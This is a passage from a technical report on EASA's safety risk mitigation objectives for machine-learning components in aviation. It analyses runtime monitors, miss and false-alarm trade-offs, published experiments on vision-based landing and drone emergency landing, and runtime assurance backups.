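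EASA also tells applicants to review the "qualitative nature" of some analyses and mitigations in the other blocks. For example, the company may have dealt with flare by recording an expert's opinion that it rarely lasts more than a second. That opinion is weaker evidence than a measurement, and a project could contain a dozen like it, each of which looked acceptable when reviewed.

### SRM-02: the protections EASA lists

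EASA names two protections as "anticipated" means of compliance with SRM-02, meaning it expects to accept them as ways of meeting the objective. Applicants may propose others.

One form of mitigation is to monitor the constituent's output, passivate the AI-based system when the monitor raises an alarm, and recover with a traditional backup. In the landing aid, conventional software could compare the position calculated from the camera image with the position from satellite navigation. If the two differed by more than a set distance, the software would remove the guidance from the display, and the pilot would continue with a radio landing aid or by eye. If the software only detected the error, the wrong guidance would stay on the display. The backup is needed because passivation removes the guidance without replacing it.

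The other is to let the user switch the function off, "when relevant", so that erroneous outputs do not distract them. This would work well for a display that keeps outlining a motorway as if it were a runway, but it would do little about guidance that is thirty metres off to one side in fog, because the pilot would have no reason to turn it off.

An off switch therefore depends on how well the pilot can recognise a failure, which EASA covers in the human factors block. Under objective HF-31, the system should be able to diagnose a failure and present the relevant information to the user. Under HF-32, it should also be able to propose a solution, and EASA suggests giving users contingency plans such as backup systems, manual procedures or other sources of information. A company that relies on the switch would need to meet these objectives well.

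The switch also seems better suited to Level 1 than to Level 2. A pilot can turn off a distracting display and keep flying as before, but after turning off a system that is steering the aircraft, the pilot has to take over immediately, perhaps at two hundred feet.

EASA wants the company to evaluate whatever protection it chooses in the safety assessment and, where necessary, to set and verify safety requirements for it, which may include independence from the AI/ML constituent. This is probably the most important requirement in SRM-02, because the company has to analyse how the protection itself can fail. For example, a monitor that wrongly removes good guidance at three hundred feet causes a loss of guidance, which is a failure condition with its own class and probability limit.

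### Licensing an AI agent

EASA also mentions licensing an AI-based agent as a possibility "in a wider horizon". It credits the idea to two 2019 works, one by Javier Nuñez and colleagues and the other by the ECATA Group. EASA describes no procedure for licensing and does not include it in the means listed under SRM-02.

The term suggests an analogy with human pilots. A candidate trains for a minimum number of hours, passes written and flying tests, and receives a licence for particular kinds of aircraft and conditions. Nobody traces the pilot's decisions back to written requirements, but the pilot must pass regular checks, and the authority can withdraw the licence. For the landing system, an authority might test the network on several thousand simulated approaches, then allow it to operate only in daylight at airfields with a working radio landing aid. The authority could relax those restrictions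 as the network built a good record.

Licensing a network is attractive because nobody has to understand its internal workings. However, an examiner can learn a lot about a human candidate from a short test because people tend to fail in familiar ways. A pilot who can find the runway at one airfield will almost certainly recognise the runway at the next, but a network that has learned to rely on approach lights may not. The authority would therefore need to test a network on far more cases than a human, and confirming a very low error rate would take so many cases that testing would be impractical.

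A licence also does not prevent a wrong output during a landing. Most of the protection would come from the restrictions attached to the licence, such as use only in daylight, rather than from the examination. One advantage over human licensing is that a single examination result would apply to every identical copy of the network. If the developer retrained the network, the authority would need to examine the new version.

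### What mitigation may and may not cover

EASA allows mitigation to cover gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but not in the trustworthiness analysis, which includes the safety assessment, information security and the ethics-based assessment. EASA does not mention the parts of the human factors block unrelated to explainability, such as teamwork between pilot and system, but its use of the word "solely" implies that mitigation cannot cover those either.

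Mitigation may cover the gap left by an unrepresentative dataset, such as the training set with only forty snowy images, because EASA asks for complete and representative data as part of learning assurance. A monitor that compares the camera's position estimate with satellite navigation could catch many of the errors in snow, even if nobody knew why the network made them. The company could instead remove snow from the ODD, but it would then need a way to keep the network from being used when it snows.

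It is less clear what happens when the ODD itself is wrong, for example because it has no parameter for wet runways that reflect the sky. In Issue 01, EASA placed the definition of the ODD in the trustworthiness analysis, under objective CO-04, but also included the ODD among the requirements that developers must capture for learning assurance, under DA-02. The same defect could therefore fall on either side of the limit. The better reading seems to be that the company must correct the ODD, because it judges its data against the ODD. A monitor might still catch errors on reflective runways before anyone noticed the omission, but the company could not claim to have planned for them.

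An unexplained output is a clearer case for mitigation. Suppose the network occasionally places one runway corner far from its true position, and engineers cannot work out why from the images. This is a gap in explainability, so mitigation may cover it. The monitor works without an explanation because it checks only whether the resulting position is plausible.

The monitor does not supply the missing explanation, though. After an incident, investigators would know that the monitor had removed the guidance, but they might not know whether the same thing would happen at other airfields. The company might have to restrict the whole fleet while it looked for the cause. A monitor and an explainability objective also treat outputs differently. The monitor rightly lets through a correct output that nobody can explain, and an output can be wrong for a reason that engineers understand well.

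The company may not use mitigation to make up for an incomplete hazard analysis. For example, it may have assessed missing guidance and guidance to the wrong position but overlooked the possibility that the display freezes and keeps showing an old image. It has to fill that gap in the safety assessment whatever protection it adds.

The rule is practical because the company needs the hazard analysis to design a monitor. The analysis shows which outputs are dangerous, how severe their effects are and how quickly something has to intervene. A monitor that looks for implausible positions would miss the frozen display for the first second or two, because the old position is still close to the true one. EASA also wants the company to evaluate the protection within the safety assessment, so using the protection to excuse gaps in that assessment would be circular.

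The company can still use a monitor to guard against the frozen display. It first adds the failure to the hazard analysis, then perhaps adds a timer that blanks the screen when no new image arrives. This is ordinary safety engineering that the company would also do for a display without machine learning.

The same applies to information security. If nobody has considered that an attacker could alter the runway database, a monitor that uses the same database may accept a false position. An output monitor seems to contribute nothing to the ethics-based assessment, since it cannot, for instance, determine whether the company handles recordings of pilots lawfully.

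### How much mitigation is enough

In SRM-01, EASA does not say how much coverage is "sufficient". It sets no minimum number of objectives and does not distinguish more important objectives from less important ones.

Some vagueness is probably unavoidable. A rule such as "meet 90% of the objectives" would be worse, because an applicant could satisfy it without having a usable test set. But the vagueness means that two applicants with the same gaps could reach different conclusions about whether their coverage is sufficient. Each has some incentive to decide that it is, because a monitor and a backup cost money. EASA then has to settle the question project by project.

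The amount of protection is just as open. EASA wants the strategy to be "commensurate with the residual risk/unknown", but a risk and an unknown call for different treatment. When a company has measured the risk, it can calculate how good the protection must be. Take a network that produces dangerous errors at a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, and suppose that each error that gets past the monitor causes a major failure, for which the limit is 10⁻⁵. If the backup always works, the monitor's miss rate can be at most

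10⁻⁵ / (3.6 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.028,

so it has to catch about 97% of the errors. Suppose, though, that the company never tested lens flare, and that flare makes the true error rate ten times higher. The monitor would then have to catch about 99.7% of the errors. A company that hasn't tested flare cannot tell which figure applies, and a gap in explainability may give it no error rate to start from.

One cautious approach would be to assume that the network is wrong whenever it operates in the untested conditions, and design the protection accordingly. This could work for lens flare if the company can estimate how often it occurs, but it would be very demanding for a gap that might affect any image. EASA does not say whether it expects applicants to make this assumption, and it sets no figures for the monitor's miss rate or false alarm rate in the SRM block.

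### From Issue 01 to Issue 02

EASA wrote almost all of this text for Issue 01 of its concept paper, which covered only Level 1 systems, those that assist a human. Issue 01 already contained SRM-01 and SRM-02, the five considerations, the two protections, the reference to licensing and the limit on what mitigation may cover. EASA kept the section in the February 2023 draft of Issue 02 and made safety risk mitigation one of the four blocks in its roadmap that May. The concept paper grew from 174 pages in Issue 01 to 283 in the final Issue 02, but the two mitigation objectives changed only in minor wording, such as "cybersecurity" becoming "information security".

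The lack of change in the SRM text matters because the rest of the document did change. Issue 02 added Level 2 systems, which can act as well as advise, but one of the two listed protections was still an off switch for avoiding distraction. Learning assurance and explainability were separate building blocks in Issue 01, but in Issue 02 EASA divided explainability between the AI assurance and human factors blocks. The SRM text still refers to "the explainability and learning assurance building blocks", so applicants have to work out which parts of the new structure it covers.

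### The 2025 proposal

EASA carried safety risk mitigation over from its concept paper into the draft rules in NPA 2025-07. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article about those rules, EASA names it as one of the framework's key elements, alongside technical robustness, explainability and human oversight. This doesn't show whether EASA kept the two objectives in their old form.

EASA also told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems may be and does not permit them to keep learning in service. Developers would instead retrain a model offline and introduce it as a controlled change. The ban makes mitigation easier to assess because a company can test a monitor against one fixed version of the network. After an update, the company would have to check whether the monitor catches the new version's errors.

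In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, rejects the block's premise for safety-critical uses. It considers black-box systems unsuitable for these uses if people cannot understand or track the inputs, processing and decision-making. That standard would probably exclude most deep neural networks from such uses, however well a conventional backup protected the aircraft. The association adds that labelling a system "AI" is no reason to accept less control or understanding of it, which is a fair warning against using mitigation to justify less evidence. EASA's cap on criticality narrows the disagreement for now.

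### Proposed Issue 03 and the operational oversight system

Proposed Issue 03 may bring the largest change to the SRM block. mefby's blog post on the draft's foreword and introduction describes the block as managing the dangers of advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight. In Issue 02, mitigation instead addresses missing evidence about a model at any AI Level.

mefby also reports two new forms of oversight for Level 3 systems. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system sends an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates the human who would otherwise be watching. According to mefby, EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight. mefby discusses the oversight system together with the human role, and doesn't place it in the SRM block.

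In its announcement of the draft, EASA (2026) confirms the extension to advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent, but does not mention a new purpose for the SRM block or an operational oversight system. Both points therefore rest on mefby's account, a summary for non-experts that describes the block in a single phrase. EASA may have restricted the block to Level 3 or may only have used Level 3 as the most obvious example.

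If EASA restricted the block to advanced automation, a Level 1 applicant with incomplete learning assurance, such as the company with the landing aid, would lose the route that Issue 02 provides, unless EASA moved that route to another block. If EASA only changed the emphasis, the company could still use it.

An oversight system that replaces a person would also be much harder to build than an output monitor. The monitor in the landing aid only compares two positions. A person supervising a flight also notices worsening weather, another aircraft still on the runway, or something that just looks odd. A developer might need machine learning to build a system that detects all of this, and would then need assurance evidence for that system too. A machine also might not satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight.

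EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities leaves out the safety risk mitigation block. It lists four themes: AI assurance, transparency and explainability, human oversight and human factors, and ethics and societal acceptance. The omission doesn't mean that EASA has abandoned mitigation. The paper is an overview for other authorities, and its themes also leave out the safety assessment, which EASA has not given up. The paper includes alerting, override and recovery under human oversight, and it refers readers to Proposed Issue 03, which still counts safety risk mitigation among the four building blocks.

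### Early applications

Researchers on the European project SafeOPS have already tried to work with the objectives. The project studied whether machine learning could warn tower controllers when an approaching aircraft was likely to abandon its landing and go around. Its *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence for ATM* (air traffic management) has a section on the top-level SRM objectives before the chapter on the predictive model and its learning assurance.

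A tool like this is a good test of SRM-01 because controllers can still work without it. If it gives too many false warnings, they can switch it off and manage the traffic as before. If it fails to predict a go-around, they are no worse off than without the tool, as long as they were still prepared for one. But if controllers began over time to space aircraft more closely whenever the tool showed no warning, a missed prediction would become dangerous, and an off switch would not help. The company would then need a stronger protection, even though the software and its AI Level had not changed.

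Commercial products seem to be starting with similar aids. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first applications might be runway overrun alerting, which warns a crew that the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by traffic detection. Dubois expected both within twelve months. Both are sensible candidates for simple mitigation because they alert a crew that already has other ways of doing the task. For overrun alerting, a conventional calculation from speed, position and runway length could also check the network's output.

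Dubois was reporting an expectation, not an approval. Some certification projects already apply EASA's concept papers, but these are not approvals either. Ryan reports that attendees at EASA's AI conference in September 2026 voted on ten AI systems selected from 50 submissions. One was a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides. Being selected did not make a system certified, and Ryan does not report that EASA had certified any of the ten.

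More autonomous systems will probably be approved later. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and the first at Level 3B in 2050. If that timetable is roughly right, the first companies to use SRM-01 and SRM-02 will be making Level 1 aids. Restricting the block to advanced automation would then leave it with almost no users for about a decade.

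## Runtime monitors for machine-learning components

A runtime monitor is a function that checks a component during operation and raises an alarm when it detects a problem. It can check the component's inputs, internal state or outputs. EASA lists output monitoring among the protections it expects to accept, but a monitor is useful only if it catches enough dangerous errors without rejecting too much good guidance. (What the aircraft does after an alarm is a separate design problem.)

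Several research communities have built runtime monitors and use overlapping terms for them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting monitors by the inputs they should reject. An image may violate the operational design domain (ODD), for example because the aircraft is banking too steeply. It may lie inside the ODD but differ from the training images, which makes it "out of distribution" (OOD). Or it may be "out of model scope" (OMS), meaning that the monitored network gets it wrong.

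OMS matters most for safety, but nobody can test for it directly, because that would require knowing the right answer. ODD and OOD monitors instead detect risky inputs, which are not the same as errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may have seen too few examples to learn it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was well represented in its training data, and a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to flag that sign.

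### Operating conditions

An ODD monitor is usually a list of rules. The developer writes each limit of the ODD as a range, and the monitor raises an alarm if any current value from other sensors is out of range. In the landing study by Dario and colleagues, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4 degrees of the centreline, and rolled by no more than 10 degrees.

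A network's operational design domain (ODD) can be much narrower than the aircraft's own operating limits. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flights of a drone that stood in for an air taxi and used a network to look for people on the landing site. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, but the network's ODD covered only heights of 20 to 50 metres and speeds of up to 10 metres per second. A person covers fewer pixels when seen from higher up, and faster flight can blur the image. At 70 metres the drone would be within its own limits, but the monitor would flag the network's output as unreliable.

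Developers can specify and test such rules as they do other conventional software. In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues wrote rules for unmanned aircraft in a formal language. Most of the rules needed only a fixed amount of memory, which is useful when the monitor shares a computer with the flight controls.

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor would detect an approach from too far off the centreline. But it misses every error the network makes under permitted conditions, and it can't enforce a limit that no sensor measures. Dario and colleagues required clear daylight in their ODD, but their dataset had no weather information, so their monitor checked only the aircraft's position and orientation and would have accepted an image full of fog.

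### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares each new input with the training data. Dario and colleagues used a simple version based on work by Torens and colleagues. For every training image, they calculated four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a probability distribution to each number and chose cut-offs that excluded the most extreme values, such as the outer 1%. In operation, the monitor calculates the same four numbers for the camera image and raises an alarm if any falls outside its cut-offs.

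A monitor that compares an image's statistics with those of the training data detects an image washed out by glare, but misses unfamiliar content with ordinary statistics, such as a straight road that the network mistakes for a runway. Because the monitor checks each statistic separately, it can also miss an odd combination, such as a dark image with many edges, when darkness and edges were each common in training but never occurred together.

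More elaborate monitors analyze the content of the image. One type uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and rebuild the training images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers the alarm. However, the applicant then has to assure a second neural network.

### Internal activity and stated uncertainty

Other monitors use signals from inside the network. Dario and colleagues built a "box" monitor for a network that draws a rectangle around the runway. They ran the network on the training images and recorded the values in its last layer for each correct detection. They grouped similar sets of values and enclosed each group in a box, which sets a permitted range for each value. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if a new detection's values fall outside every box.

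The box monitor could catch a rectangle drawn around a car park if the network's internal values differ from those for real runways. It misses errors that produce ordinary internal values. It also cannot catch the network's failure to detect a runway, because it only examines detections.

A network can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained one to output a position and a standard deviation for each runway corner. The training penalises confident errors heavily, but also needlessly large uncertainties. A simple monitor could reject any image where a standard deviation exceeds a threshold, such as three pixels.

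This would work well when haze hides the far end of the runway and the network outputs a large uncertainty, but it fails when the network outputs a small uncertainty for a wrong answer. Valentin and colleagues warn that the uncertainty estimates are reliable only on data to which the network generalises well, and that on other data the network can be "highly confident yet severely incorrect". The monitor is therefore least dependable on unfamiliar images, where the company needs it most.

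### Plausibility of the output

A plausibility monitor compares the output with facts from outside the network. It could compare the camera's position estimate with satellite navigation, or check that the aircraft has not apparently moved 200 metres in a tenth of a second. Valentin and colleagues use the known shape of the runway. Their method adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite from disagreements among the signals. It works as follows:

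1. The network estimates the positions of the four runway corners in the image, with an uncertainty for each.
2. Conventional software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
3. The software calculates where the corners of the real runway would appear from that position.
4. It measures the gaps between these points and the network's estimates, scales them by the stated uncertainties, and adds up their squares.
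5. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Four corners give eight coordinates, but position and orientation have only six unknowns. The two extra coordinates make the check possible. With only six, the software could usually find a position and orientation that fitted them perfectly, however wrong the coordinates were.

Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,261 validation images from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches. Their network placed the runway corners to within 0.8 pixels on average, but it sometimes put the far end of the runway much too close, in one case by 184 metres. They therefore introduced an error of that size into all the predictions, and the resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one size of one type of error.

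The method misses errors that move all four corners consistently. If the network picks out a parallel runway with the same dimensions, the corners fit the database perfectly, and the software calculates a position that is wrong by the distance between the two runways. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated and cannot detect perfectly correlated ones. A comparison with satellite navigation would probably catch the parallel-runway error.

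A pilot also needs to know how wrong the position could be when there is no alarm. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates a "protection level", an upper limit on the error that holds with a stated probability even if the monitor has missed a fault. If the protection level exceeds the largest error that is safe for the operation, the system counts as unavailable.

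In a simulation of a runway 50 metres wide, with corner estimates typically off by a pixel, the protection level for four corners and an aircraft 2 kilometres away was more than 700 metres along the approach and tens of metres sideways. The absence of an alarm would therefore not guarantee that the aircraft was lined up with the runway. When another instrument supplied the orientation, the protection level fell to less than 140 metres along the approach and about 2.5 metres sideways. At 1 kilometre, using thirty points on the runway instead of four also cut the protection level along the approach from over 400 metres to under 26.

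With four corners and an unknown orientation, these limits cover a fault in only one corner. Misplacing the far end moves two corners, so the monitor may miss other errors of this kind even though it caught the 184-metre one.

### How many errors a monitor may miss

As before, dividing the target by the network's dangerous error rate gives the highest acceptable miss rate, provided that the backup always works. If dangerous errors occur at 10⁻³ per hour and the target is 10⁻⁷, the limit for a hazardous failure, the result is

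10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴,

so the monitor may miss at most one dangerous error in 10,000.

This is hard to demonstrate. By the same calculation as for the network's own error rate, the monitor would have to catch about 46,000 independent dangerous errors, without missing any, to give 99% confidence. At 10⁻³ errors per hour, the network would take 46 million hours to produce them. For a major failure, the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the monitor may miss one error in a hundred, and catching 460 in a row would be enough. Those errors would still take 460,000 hours to occur naturally, as long as it would take to demonstrate the 10⁻⁵ limit directly by testing the network and monitor together.

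A monitor therefore saves test time only if the developer can create errors artificially, by corrupting images or moving corners, as Valentin and colleagues did. The measured miss rate then applies to the artificial errors, so the developer has to argue that real ones are no harder to detect. This argument seems to be the weakest step in most claims about monitors, because the errors developers know how to create are mostly ones they already understand, while a monitor must also catch errors that nobody anticipated.

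A monitor's miss rate also varies with operating conditions. In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) calculate risk by multiplying the rate of a threat by the probability that each protective barrier fails, and let those probabilities change with conditions. In their simulated car, automatic emergency braking becomes less likely to prevent a collision as rain gets heavier. Similarly, a landing monitor might miss one error in 10,000 in clear weather and one in ten in fog. If 2% of dangerous errors happen in fog, the average miss rate is about 0.0021, or 21 times the limit.

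Adding monitors lowers the calculated rate of missed errors. Two monitors that each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in 10,000 if their misses were independent. Hartsell and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. It is doubtful for monitors that share a camera or were trained on the same images, since they may miss the same errors.

Bruvik and colleagues apply the same division to the runway corners. They assume that each corner estimate has a fault with probability 10⁻⁴, so the chance of a fault in one of the four is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. They allot half of a total risk of 10⁻⁵ to undetected faults, which gives an allowed miss rate of

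0.5 × 10⁻⁵ / (4 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.0125.

The fault probability is a placeholder. Satellite navigation has years of monitoring data on how often satellites fail, but Bruvik and colleagues point out that no comparable statistics exist for neural networks that locate points in an image.

The result is also sensitive to this number. If the true fault probability were 10⁻³ per corner, two corners would be wrong at once with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The monitor does not cover such double faults, so they would use up more than half of the total risk. Under the same formulas, the allowed miss rate would fall to about 0.0005, so a tenfold increase in the fault probability would make the requirement on the monitor 25 times stricter. The calculation also treats faults in different corners as independent, although a misplaced runway end affects two corners together.

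### Setting the alarm threshold

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more errors but rejects more correct outputs. For example, the runway geometry check has two spare coordinates, so if the network's uncertainties are accurate, the probability that a correct output's score exceeds a threshold T is e^(−T/2).

The table uses this formula for a system that checks ten independent images a second and raises an alarm after a single bad score. The last column is for a fault that shifts the spare coordinates by six standard deviations.

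| Threshold T | False alarms per correct image | Average time between false alarms | Chance of missing the fault in one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 1% | 10 seconds | 0.1% |
| 13.8 | 0.1% | 100 seconds | 0.8% |
| 23.0 | 0.001% | 2.8 hours | 10% |
| 34.8 | 0.0000028% | 1,000 hours | 43% |

The last row matters because a false alarm takes guidance away from the pilot. Even on a clear day, when losing guidance is only a minor failure, the indicative limit is 10⁻³ losses per hour, or one in 1,000 hours. A monitor that meets this limit would miss the fault in almost half of the images. Larger faults are easier to detect, and a lasting fault gives the monitor several chances to detect it, but no threshold in the table gives both a low miss rate and rare false alarms.

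Rare errors also mean that most alarms are false. Suppose dangerous errors occur once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor catches all of them but raises a false alarm every 100 hours. In 1,000 hours the crew would get eleven alarms, ten of them false. Crews might reasonably start to distrust the monitor.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several bad scores in a row. With a false alarm rate of 1% per image, requiring three in a row would reduce false alarms from one every ten seconds to about one every 28 hours, but would add a delay of 0.3 seconds. As with the network's own errors, this works only if the false alarms are isolated.

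*Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes combining three kinds of check to catch persistent errors as well as isolated ones. The first examines the current output, the second covers the recent past and could reveal oscillations, and the third extrapolates the trend into the near future. The paper reports results only for the first kind.

The trade-off also depends on how accurate the network's stated uncertainties are. The monitor raises too many false alarms over normal errors if they are too small, and misses real faults if they are too large. Valentin and colleagues recommend erring slightly towards larger uncertainties to keep the monitor sensitive to faults, but by their own description of the test, this would make it less sensitive.

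### An early test: drone emergency landing

Researchers have tested some of these monitors in complete systems. An early example is *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022), which studies a drone that has to find a safe landing place in a city after a failure. A network labels each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on. Conventional software then finds and ranks areas away from roads, cars and buildings. The monitor checks these areas in order, starting with the best, until it accepts one. If it rejects all of them, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

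Guerin and colleagues tested three monitors on 70 images taken from a height of about 50 metres:

- The *high-definition* monitor runs the same network again at full resolution, but only on the small area around the candidate. Processing the whole image at this resolution would take about a minute.
- The *classification hierarchy* builds on this check and also rejects an area if the network is unsure whether part of it is safe. Doubt between tree and low vegetation is acceptable, but doubt between tree and road is not.
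- *Monte Carlo dropout* runs the network ten times on the candidate area, each time with random parts switched off, and uses the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty.

On unaltered images, the high-definition monitor rejected 82% of the unsafe areas and 10.5% of the safe ones. Adding the classification hierarchy raised these figures to 90% and 19%. All three together rejected 91% of the unsafe areas and 21% of the safe ones, but the check took 36 seconds per image instead of two.

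Guerin and colleagues also measured the effect on the whole system, using a hazard score between 0 and 1 for the drone's landing place. The high-definition monitor alone improved the average score by 0.144. Adding the classification hierarchy reduced the improvement to 0.122, even though the combination caught more unsafe areas. When a monitor rejects a good landing place, the drone has to accept a worse one or drop where it is, so false alarms directly reduced safety.

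The monitor's performance depended heavily on image quality. In artificial fog, the high-definition monitor caught only 66% of the unsafe areas. With motion blur it caught 94%, but it also rejected half of the safe areas, and the improvement in the hazard score shrank to 0.026. Guerin and colleagues concluded that existing monitors were not robust enough for critical systems. The lowest miss rate on unaltered images was still about 9%, and a test with 70 images was far too small to demonstrate a miss rate near one in 10,000.

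### Monitors for vision-based landing

Dario and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, with a small object detector that draws a rectangle around the runway. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a false rectangle. The standard for a correct rectangle was fairly strict, since its overlap with the true rectangle had to be at least 70% of the total area the two covered. The network got 20.2% of the test images wrong.

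They then applied the ODD, OOD and box monitors described above, separately and in sequence. They reported the results as shares of all images, which the table converts into the share of wrong images each monitor caught and the share of correct images it rejected.

| Monitor | Wrong images caught | Correct images rejected | Undetected wrong images, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
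| ODD rules | 23% | 20% | 15.6% |
| OOD (image statistics) | 20% | 19% | 16.1% |
| Box monitor (internal activity) | 20% | 8% | 16.2% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 10.5% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would score 20% in both of the middle columns. The ODD and OOD monitors did barely better than that, so on these images their alarms were almost unrelated to whether the network was wrong. The box monitor was clearly better than chance.

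As Dario and colleagues emphasise, the monitors complement each other in that the gains from combining them nearly add up. The same would be true of two monitors that rejected images at random. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught errors on another 2.3% of all images, but it also rejected another 10.8% on which the component was correct. Random rejection would have given about the same ratio.

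This slightly understates the ODD monitor's value. The monitor is meant to enforce the conditions for which the company has evidence, so it should reject an image taken outside them even if the network's output is correct. An aircraft on a normal approach would also violate the ODD less often than the test images did, so the loss of availability would be smaller in service.

A second experiment used test images corrupted with brightness changes, fog, Gaussian noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels of severity. With the mildest noise, the OOD monitor caught every error but rejected 99.8% of all images, including nearly all of the 68% that the network still got right. It did poorly on blur that imitates frosted glass, catching only 16% of the errors at medium severity.

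The box monitor performed worse as the images degraded. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The monitor caught 6% of those errors and rejected 46% of the correct images, so the network was more likely to be right when the monitor raised an alarm than when it didn't. Dario and colleagues suggest filtering out degraded images first and using the box monitor only on the rest, which seems sensible given these results.

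Published detection rates can be much higher than these because researchers define a correct alarm differently. Kaakai and Raffi report that simple brightness and blur monitors caught 90% to 100% of degraded images in factory weld inspection, with many false alarms. In that test, an independent laboratory counted an alarm as correct if the image was noticeably degraded, whether or not the network had misclassified the weld. Dario and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if the network was wrong. An applicant who quotes the first kind of figure has shown that the monitor detects degraded images, but would still need to show how often degradation causes errors and how many errors occur without it.

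The landing experiment does not measure how often the monitor misses dangerous errors, because many of the wrong rectangles might be harmless. A real system would also combine successive images and probably use a better network. But a monitor that misses half of the errors only halves the risk. Dario and colleagues also conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use. The results are much weaker than those for the geometry check on the misplaced runway end, probably because that check could use the real runway's dimensions.

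### Is a monitor as hard to build as the network?

One objection to monitoring perception is that a monitor seems to need the runway's location to judge whether the network has found the runway. A monitor that could locate the runway reliably would be as hard to build and certify as the network, and could replace it.

Delseny and colleagues explain why the usual ways to monitor a function's output often fail for machine learning. A monitor can check some functions by running the calculation backwards, such as squaring a square root, which is much easier than finding the root. Nobody can do this for a network that reports "no person on the landing site", because the report does not contain enough information to reconstruct the image. A monitor can also test a property that every correct answer must have, but such properties are hard to state for images. Comparing the network with a conventional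 function may not be possible either, because developers tend to use machine learning where no conventional method performs as well.

Checking an answer can be easier than computing it. Delseny and colleagues accept this in some cases, and suggest using a conventional function for safety while the machine-learning function provides better performance. This works well for planning and control. Finding a good route around obstacles and through changing winds is difficult, but checking that the route stays above a minimum height and inside a permitted area takes a few comparisons. Adolf and colleagues monitored limits of this kind on altitude, speed and location, but found writing the specifications "extremely difficult and expensive".

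How well a monitor can check a perception component depends mostly on whether the monitor has independent information about the scene. A runway's dimensions and location are known, so a monitor can test the estimated position without finding the runway in the image. Similarly, a monitor could use an airport map and the aircraft's position to predict roughly when a fixed "No Entry" sign should appear. If a temporary sign were missing from the map, the monitor would have to detect it in the image, as the perception component does.

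The objection is strongest when a network has to find something that could be anywhere, such as a person on a landing site or an aircraft without a transponder. A monitor can check a reported person fairly easily from the size and position of the detected figure, but a false detection would only cause an unnecessary go-around. The dangerous mistake is missing a person who is there, and checking for that means searching the whole site again.

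A second sensor can make the search easier if a crude monitor is acceptable. A thermal camera could raise an alarm for any warm spot, without distinguishing people from dogs or recently parked vehicles. This is much simpler than recognising people, but it would cause false alarms and could miss someone standing on hot tarmac. The monitor's task is easier mainly because it may reject good outputs, and how many it may reject depends on the operation. An air taxi with another landing site nearby can tolerate quite a few unnecessary go-arounds, but one with a low battery and nowhere else to land needs a monitor that can tell a person from a dog, which is almost as hard as the network's original task.

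The objection about certification also depends on the type of monitor. Existing software standards can cover fixed rules and geometric calculations, although the geometry check still relies on uncertainties that the network produces. A monitor that learns its limits from data, like the box monitor or an autoencoder, needs evidence that the data were representative. If the training set has only forty snowy images, there is little basis for setting the monitor's limits for snow, and the applicant's evidence has the same gap for the monitor as for the network.

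## Safety nets and switching to a backup

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the aircraft can still do something safe. In a runtime assurance architecture, a trusted monitor switches control from a less trusted function to a trusted backup.

### How runtime assurance works

The main aviation standard on the subject is F3269, from the standards body ASTM International. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) divides the architecture into five parts. Suppose a neural network controls the speed of an aircraft as it taxis towards a stop line:

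1. The *complex function* is the part that lacks enough assurance, in this case the network. It normally has control.
2. The *input manager* checks data before the trusted parts use them, for example by comparing the measured speed with the change in position.
3. The *safety monitor* compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the network's output, with a limit.
4. The *switch* passes on commands from whichever function the monitor selects.
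5. The *recovery function* is the backup, in this case conventional software that applies the brakes.

The monitor uses a short calculation to check that the aircraft can still stop before the line, and doesn't have to work out whether the network has chosen a good speed.

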